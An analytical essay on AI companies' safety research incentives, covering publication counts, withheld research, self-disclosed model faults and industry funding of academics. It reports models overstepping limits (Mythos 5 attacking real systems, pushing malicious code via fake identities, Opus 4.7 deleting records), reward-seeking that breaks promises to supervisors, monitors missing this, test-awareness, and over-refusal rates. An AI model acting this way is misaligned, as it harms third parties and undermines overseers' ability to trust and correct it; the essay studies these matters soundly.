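In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues used this analysis to predict what companies would do next. Companies had published few or no papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and Delaney and colleagues thought they were unlikely to gain much more incentive to study these topics. They argued that governments, charities and universities might have to fund this research, or progress would be slow.

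The forecast was wrong about model organisms. Anthropic has published a series of studies on them, including *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), which *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites. Its alignment blog also includes a replication of an earlier model organism that outsiders can use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index lists model organisms among the subjects on which researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor newcomers. Delaney and colleagues had partly allowed for this exception, noting that Anthropic pioneered the research and might continue it against its incentives.

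They may also have overlooked a use for it. *AuditBench* (2026) compares methods of finding hidden behaviours by testing them on models in which researchers have planted such behaviours. Because the researchers know what an auditor should find, they can measure how well each method works. A company that wants to catch faults before its customers do has a reason to fund this work. If this is why the research grew, the incentive analysis was incomplete but its basic idea still holds. Alternatively, Anthropic's staff may simply have thought the work important, in which case values mattered more than the analysis assumed.

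There is less evidence on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues expected the topic to become more relevant as companies released AI agents that act on their own, but they doubted that companies would feel responsible for it, because it's hard to say who is at fault when several companies' systems cause an accident together. The search missed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems that Google DeepMind had already built. Senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the board of a foundation that supports such research.

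More recent counts cover conference papers by all authors, not only those who work at companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to sort every paper that three leading conferences had accepted since 2019. It found 2,328 safety papers, including 45 on multi-agent safety and 27 on agent foundations. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goals and agency, which Delaney and colleagues put under safety by design. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,182 safety papers, including 19 on multi-agent safety and 37 on agent foundations.

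Both topics therefore remain small across the field, which is consistent with the forecast but is little evidence about companies. The same two counts include only five and three papers on model organisms, so they largely missed a topic that Anthropic regularly published on through its own website. A British government agency committed £59 million to one part of safety by design, research on AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, as one would expect if the market undersupplied such research.

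### Who publishes, and who owns them

The Future of Life Institute also counted each company's publications on extreme risks up to the end of May 2026. It started with a list by Stein-Perlman, then added later work and more companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
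| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voting control doesn't explain these differences. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, yet Google DeepMind published 40 pieces, Meta nine and xAI none. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, published fewer than Google DeepMind. If owners do shape this research, their beliefs about AI may matter more than their share of the votes.

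The totals also give little support to the idea that competition displaces safety research. Google DeepMind's yearly count fell from 13 to 9 between 2023 and 2025, but Anthropic's almost tripled, and all three leaders were on course to match or beat their 2025 figures in 2026. Still, a company can publish more safety papers while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety or, as in Gan's model, while racing harder.

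Even the companies' ranking depends on how their work is counted. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 107 conference papers with Google DeepMind researchers as authors, 74 with OpenAI researchers and 51 with Anthropic researchers. That count includes papers led by outsiders and leaves out blogs, where Anthropic publishes much of its work.

### Harm after release

The Future of Life Institute's count leaves out papers on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on developing safe systems. Neither count covers deployment-stage risk, the harm that appears once people are using a system. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) set out to include it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic,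 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half a paper. By this count, companies wrote 1,527 generative AI papers and universities wrote 3,578. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16 percent compared with 12 percent). But company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias came mainly from universities.

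Strauss and colleagues looked for research on high-stakes uses and risks by searching all the generative AI papers for keywords such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". They found 67 company papers (4 percent of the company total) and 217 university papers (6 percent of the university total). They conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, and suggest commercial incentives as one cause.

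The gap is too small to support that explanation by itself. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more papers in just over five years. Dividing the figures by topic weakens the case further:

| Topic of the keywords | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
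| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.8 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between companies and universities. Across the other six topics, companies have slightly more matches per 1,000 papers than universities, about 35 compared with 32. Three of the six universities (Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington) have medical schools, so it makes sense that their researchers write more about medicine.

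Companies and universities published on persuasion, flattery and addiction at nearly the same rate, though the numbers are tiny and the keywords for this topic also include "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. Neither group produced a paper on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. Profit should discourage companies from this research more than from any other, since a chatbot that people can't put down may earn more money. But universities had no chatbot to sell, so something else must explain at least part of why they published nothing on those two subjects.

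One possible reason is that universities lack the data. Companies can see what users ask, how models answer and when things go wrong, while outsiders rely on news reports and a few released collections of chats. Equal rates of publication therefore reflect less well on the companies than they seem to, because the companies could study these harms much more easily. Strauss and colleagues make this argument, which is stronger than the comparison between 4 and 6 percent.

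They offer a second explanation, unrelated to profit. Much alignment research grew out of worries that AI might cause human extinction, and people with those worries tend to look for danger inside the model instead of in how customers use it. The same emphasis appears well beyond the companies. *Brainrot* (2026) examined papers at leading AI conferences and found that 10 out of 18,000 in 2025 were on threats to mental and cognitive health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. In Silva's count, only 0.8 percent of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8 percent of papers on AI ethics.

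Silva's result depends partly on how the study defined safety. It followed the narrow meaning used in companies' own safety frameworks and research agendas, and so classed most work on discrimination and privacy as ethics. This gives some support to the claim that the owners of AI help decide what counts as safety. Companies also influence the field through their papers, which other researchers cite about 78 times on average, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Researchers outside the companies may neglect the same subjects partly because they build on company research and some of them depend on company money.

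Companies published on accuracy at twice the rate of universities. Of the differences that fit the critics' first prediction, which the companies' defenders share, this is the clearest. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so fixing this improves the product.

### Research that stays inside

All of these counts leave out unpublished work, and they sometimes miss published work too. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify research from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. Safety's share appeared to fall steadily at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate website, which Finke hadn't searched, and listed 15 missing items. Another noted that companies publish very little of their work on making language models more capable, so safety's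 share of published research is weak evidence of how they divide their effort.

*On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from people who have worked at the three companies. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Much of that work dealt with practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its research on extinction-level risks is published, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said it was much harder to publish work on a policy problem without offering a solution.

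The post describes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind places a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy. One said the company publishes safety research even when this hurts it commercially, although it doesn't publish everything. The other said teams weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

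Companies have some innocent reasons not to publish safety research. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and many small engineering improvements don't seem worth it. A detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a technique for understanding models might help a reckless competitor build a stronger one. A stranger worry is that future models will be trained on the research. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI become more likely to misbehave. But developers could remove such papers from their training data, so this is a weak reason not to publish them.

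Companies can have equally rational commercial reasons for withholding safety research. A company might keep a safety technique to itself so that it can advertise the safest model or be the first to comply with a new law. It might also hide a remedy that works but costs too much, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at self-driving car companies and found that they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made them reluctant to share crash data.

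These motives should leave different gaps in the published record. Researchers short of time would leave minor results unpublished, whether or not they were embarrassing, and companies worried about misuse would withhold instructions for attacks. Companies protecting their commercial interests would withhold reports of unsolved problems and unfavourable comparisons with rivals. The accounts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind include examples of this commercial withholding, which supports the critics' third prediction, that embarrassing findings stay unpublished. But the accounts come from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, and according to the post, innocent reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. All three companies have also published studies of faults in their own models, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent publication.

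Companies could share sensitive results without making them public. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The published description doesn't mention sharing remedies, which would mean giving up a commercial advantage. The post also proposes that independent auditors read companies' unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. This would take little of researchers' time and reveal nothing to criminals, so neither concern would justify refusing.

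## Company research that found faults in the company's own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published damaging findings about their own models, including some that no outsider could have made. The critics' third prediction is that embarrassing findings stay unpublished. A report counts against that prediction if the company published it before outsiders knew of the problem, gave enough detail for others to check it, and put some sales at risk. These reports also show how much a company will admit and what it loses by doing so.

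### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was selling. They relaxed some of the filters that normally surround the models, and both published their results on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in its tests for false statements. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

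Anthropic's half of the exercise had equally mixed results. According to a summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Each company therefore published comparisons that favoured its rival. A company protecting its sales would be expected to withhold them.

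The two companies started this work themselves, and no law required it. But all six models were on sale to the public, so outsiders could have found most of the faults. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, and the tests didn't delay it. OpenAI's post reporting the older models' faults also promoted GPT-5 as less prone to flattery, false statements and misuse.

The publicity was still unpleasant. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reported in its headline that the models had "Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail". Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's special access after a dispute over terms of use. Tests like these can continue only while both competitors agree to them.

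### Training that taught a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. Nobody can see the difference as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent safety lab. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leaders, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed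 the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (how often the first copy used the style) − (how often the second copy used it).

If the first copy used the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies matters because just mentioning a style in the documents might make it more common, which would raise both rates.

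The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved during training to make it more capable, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. They then tried a higher-stakes case, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could finish its task only by using it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
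|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports about 300 trials for each rate. As a check on the method, the researchers measured a model that another group had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Its gap in the coding task was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

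The snapshots had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. The finding is also awkward for OpenAI because companies cite good test results as evidence that their models are safe. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour will get good results too. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because every frontier developer is doing more of this training.

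Outsiders already knew that some models reason about their graders, but only OpenAI could supply snapshots from a training run, and no law required it to. The commercial risk was small, though, because o3 had been one of the models behind ChatGPT a year earlier and the post announced no product changes. The post recommended that developers look for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting until a model is in use.

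### Break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic came closer to meeting all three conditions on 30 July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside contractor had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

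In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 copied users' data from a real company and deleted records.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that description in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually carried on until the proof was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task. They also admitted that their checks before release had given no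 warning of misalignment this severe. One of their monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

This is the best evidence in the section against the third prediction. Anthropic reported the faults itself, withdrew an explanation that made it look better, and released the full record of the worst case for others to study. But it may have had little choice about the initial announcement. OpenAI had disclosed a security incident nine days earlier, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic also had to tell the victims, perhaps partly because of data-protection law, and any of them could have gone to the press. The experiments that overturned its first account look more clearly voluntary.

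Anthropic kept its models on sale but added tests based on the incidents, tightened its monitoring and set stricter requirements for contractors. On 9 October it revealed that a Claude model under test had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

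### A fault that a government found first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access and without the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

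AISI's security team noticed the activity, and AISI's *Incident Report* made it public on 4 August, so Anthropic gets no credit for revealing it. AISI accepted part of the blame. Errors in its instructions had sometimes made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened.

Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations. The company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also replayed the worst run many times without real internet access, and Bot Mutiny gives the results. In replays that started from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. That fell to 13 percent when researchers edited its earlier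 reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when researchers edited the record to show that the developers were real.

The institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes tests that started later in the run, when the model was about to submit the code. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 attacked every time, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Both sets of results fit Anthropic's suggestion that the model builds up a kind of momentum, so a warning works best before the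 attack begins.

The company and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the two analyses. The institute replies that the newer models may have recognised the test. In 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often.

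Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but the more flattering one came from Anthropic, which has a product to sell. Even an honest researcher there might favour it, having seen the training and helped to improve it. That is a good reason for outsiders to examine the same records, and in this case Anthropic agreed to let AISI's researchers do so.

Anthropic had been less open about its next model, Mythos 5.1, which it released without first submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the summer's incidents, so it may have worried about containment. It may also have wanted to avoid another bad report.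 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did go through AISI's tests before release. On 28 September the institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which found more attacks by Astra than by two earlier OpenAI models.

### A model kept off the market

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Selected organisations could use it for defence through Project Glasswing, a $100 million programme. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company called it its "best-aligned model" but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

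AISI's tests suggest that the danger was real, although some people dismissed the restriction as marketing. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The restriction delayed general release by about four months at most, since by early August Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a public model with safety filters, while offering its sibling Mythos 5 by invitation only. If we assume that general release would have added $100 million to $1 billion a month to sales, Anthropic gave up at most $400 million to $4 billion in sales. If computing would have absorbed half of that, the lost profit was at most $200 million to $2 billion. Even the highest sales estimate is below the $5 billion that four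 months of computing power costs under Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic's computers were already busy, because customers for the new model would then have displaced customers for the old ones.

Even the low estimate is a lot of money to give up when no law required it, which counts against the critics' second prediction, that companies facing competition cut costly safety measures. But Anthropic could still use the model itself, and a developer in a race loses less by withholding a model from customers than by withholding it from its own engineers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the company added a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that use had begun.

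Anthropic also published the model's faults at length. Some of this may have been compulsory, because California had begun to require large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. More surprisingly, Anthropic admitted that a technical error had exposed the model's private reasoning to its scoring software in about 8 percent of training episodes. This could teach a model to hide its reasoning from the people checking it, and outsiders could not have discovered the error.

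### What disclosure buys

Self-interest could explain most of these disclosures. Anthropic sells its models partly on safety, and frankness about faults makes its other assurances more believable. Frankness also attracts researchers who might not work for a secretive company, and it supports Anthropic's political aims. In its September assessment, the company cites the incidents as a reason to slow AI development through a coordinated agreement. Disclosure can also do little commercial harm, since the company involved had a newer model to offer by the time each of the detailed studies appeared. Some reports are also mainly reassuring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible.

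If admitting faults were easy and profitable for every developer, though, they would all do it. AISI's post on GPT-6 Astra links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts of recent incidents, but for a similar incident at Meta it links to a press report. Meta and xAI also publish far less safety research. The cynic can reply that Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gains less from a reputation for careful models. This reply is plausible and makes the cynical account more precise. If it is right, companies that sell AI to cautious businesses will admit more faults than companies that don't, whatever their leaders believe.

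Disclosure can also hurt a company. The Record reports that the summer's incidents rattled policymakers and raised questions about who should be liable. If such admissions start to bring lawsuits or lose contracts, a company that cared only about its reputation should disclose less, while a sincere one should continue. A company would also show sincerity if it described a serious fault in its best-selling model before it had a remedy or a replacement. An independent auditor could provide a better test by comparing the findings a company published with those it kept back. If the unpublished ones were consistently more damaging, and neither security nor lack of time explained why, that would strongly support the cynical reading. Anthropic says it is drawing up criteria for what it reports and when, which would make it easier to judge what it leaves out if it publishes the criteria and keeps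 to them.

A company's motive for doing research doesn't affect whether its findings are true. The reliability of the reward-seeking experiment depends on its method, and anyone can read the released record of Mythos 5's attack. But motive does help predict which faults a company will look for next, and whether it will still report them when doing so hurts the company more. A company that wants a good reputation can produce honest research for years, provided that its customers care about the subject and outsiders can catch it lying. But wanting a good reputation gives it little reason to study harms that its customers don't notice or would rather not hear about.

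## Company money and the independence of outside researchers

If companies have little reason to study harms that their customers don't notice, the work may fall to universities and nonprofits. They don't sell models, so they lose no sales when one looks bad. But much of their funding comes from technology companies or from people who got rich by owning them. Outsiders also need a developer's permission to study its newest models closely.

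### Professors with company grants

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the funding of tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

| Professors | Company money | No company money | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases | Funded, as a share of everyone |
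|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The 52 percent is probably too high. A professor with a sparse website was counted as funded if it mentioned one Google award, but excluded as unknown if it mentioned none. A single small grant at any point in a career was also enough to count as funded. Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have company money than other AI researchers, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out potential critics.

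The paper compares these grants with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 American cigarette makers bought full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 boasted of $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this science was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive. They looked for research that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

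Technology companies likewise began paying for ethics research as their public reputation declined. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies intend to distort it. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to hand over internal documents that revealed their motives, and nobody has a comparable collection for AI. AI companies can also often fix a fault in their product and sell more as a result, whereas cigarette makers couldn't remove the danger without giving up the cigarette.

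### Needing what the companies own

Refusing grants might not make researchers independent. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that AI's progress in the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Anyone who studies modern AI therefore needs resources those companies own, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about it. The danger is capture, in which a research field comes to serve the industry it should examine. Whittaker compares the companies to the US military during the Cold War, which shaped what universities studied and helped punish dissenters.

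More recent figures show that direct company funding of AI papers is fairly limited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funders named in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 4 percent of papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, the last year covered. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers, and most of the rest named no funder. This is compatible with the Grey Hoodie figures, since a professor can take one company grant and still write dozens of papers without company funding. But acknowledgements often leave out free computing, data and past jobs, which are closer to the dependence that worries Whittaker.

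Company-funded papers are cited more, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding, but this comparison is unfair because the second group had to meet a higher threshold. The 12 percent corresponds to 570 papers with at least 570 citations each, and the 4 percent to 893 papers with at least 893 citations each.

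The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", and company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average. However, papers with other funding, and papers with none, had an even stronger tendency to cite papers in their own group. The citation gap is real, but it may exist because companies pick strong researchers or pay for software that everybody uses. The study also did not examine whether company-funded papers reach conclusions that suit the companies.

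### How honest research can mislead

Medical researchers have measured that effect. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, which assesses medical research. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27 percent more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, even though they did at least as well on the usual checks for bias. In 2013 Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined earlier reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Ten of the 12 conclusions from reviews without ties to the food industry supported a link. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with such ties were that the evidence was insufficient. These numbers are small, but both groups of reviews covered the same field.

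Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how this can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose 100 researchers want to know why some teenagers spend hours a day talking to chatbots. Half study how the chatbots work, half study the teenagers' personalities, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then gives grants to 30 of the personality researchers, who can now publish four papers a year each. The field's yearly output goes from 100 papers of each kind to 160 on personality and 100 on chatbots. Nobody has changed their mind or altered a result, but 62 percent of the papers are now about the teenagers' personalities.

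The imbalance can grow because funded researchers train more students and win more promotions. In heart research, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leaders in the field. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that social media companies have had a similar influence. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on how to discourage users from sharing false stories. The research may be accurate and useful, but it directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of the platforms.

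Choices about statistics can also favour a company. Meta and a group of academics ran an experiment on the 2020 US election in which staying off Meta's platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. If the platform had no effect, a result that large would occur by chance only 1.5 percent of the time. Because the researchers were testing many outcomes, they followed standard practice and corrected for the greater risk of a fluke. This raised the figure to 7.6 percent, above the usual limit of 5 percent, so they reported no significant effect. But Meta had used a limit of 10 percent in a study of its platform's benefits to well-being.

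The election project also shows how much power a company has over research when it controls access. Meta had to approve every experiment, and the academic leaders already had ties to the company. The outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that 63 temporary measures introduced by Meta had reduced the amount of harmful content on its platforms during the research.

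AI models are easier to study than social media in one respect, because anyone with an account can question a chatbot. But testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, even for a government institute, as AISI found with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Outsiders could still do much more research on deployment-stage risk, because some of it depends more on volunteers than on confidential company information. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 percent of whom worked at universities. They found that the main obstacle to research with human subjects was a lack of time, money and participants. This may help explain why universities have neglected some of the same harms as companies.

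### Nonprofits and the owners of AI shares

Private donors could pay for more of this work. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, gives rough estimates of what the largest donors spend on AI safety.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Gives mainly on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | $60m | $350m |
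| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also makes investments | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Distributes Jaan Tallinn's money | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |

Including a few smaller funders, the 2026 estimates total about $1.8 billion, though some money may be counted twice. More than half comes from Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient gives a lower total for 2025, $351 million, but likewise expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

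The field's largest donor already had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta, and was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that he and his wife, Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

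Far more money may be coming from Anthropic itself. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Employees have pledged about $23 billion more in stock, and the company has promised roughly $53 billion in matching donations. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since many of these donors also care about global health and animal welfare. But 1 percent of the founders' pledge would exceed Coefficient's expected AI spending in 2026.

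Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a fund for the public benefit. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company says it keeps its safety research in-house because such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". That fits the critics' first prediction, that companies do the safety work that improves their products. But the fund's first example of a problem to tackle is job losses caused by AI, a harm critics expect owners to ignore.

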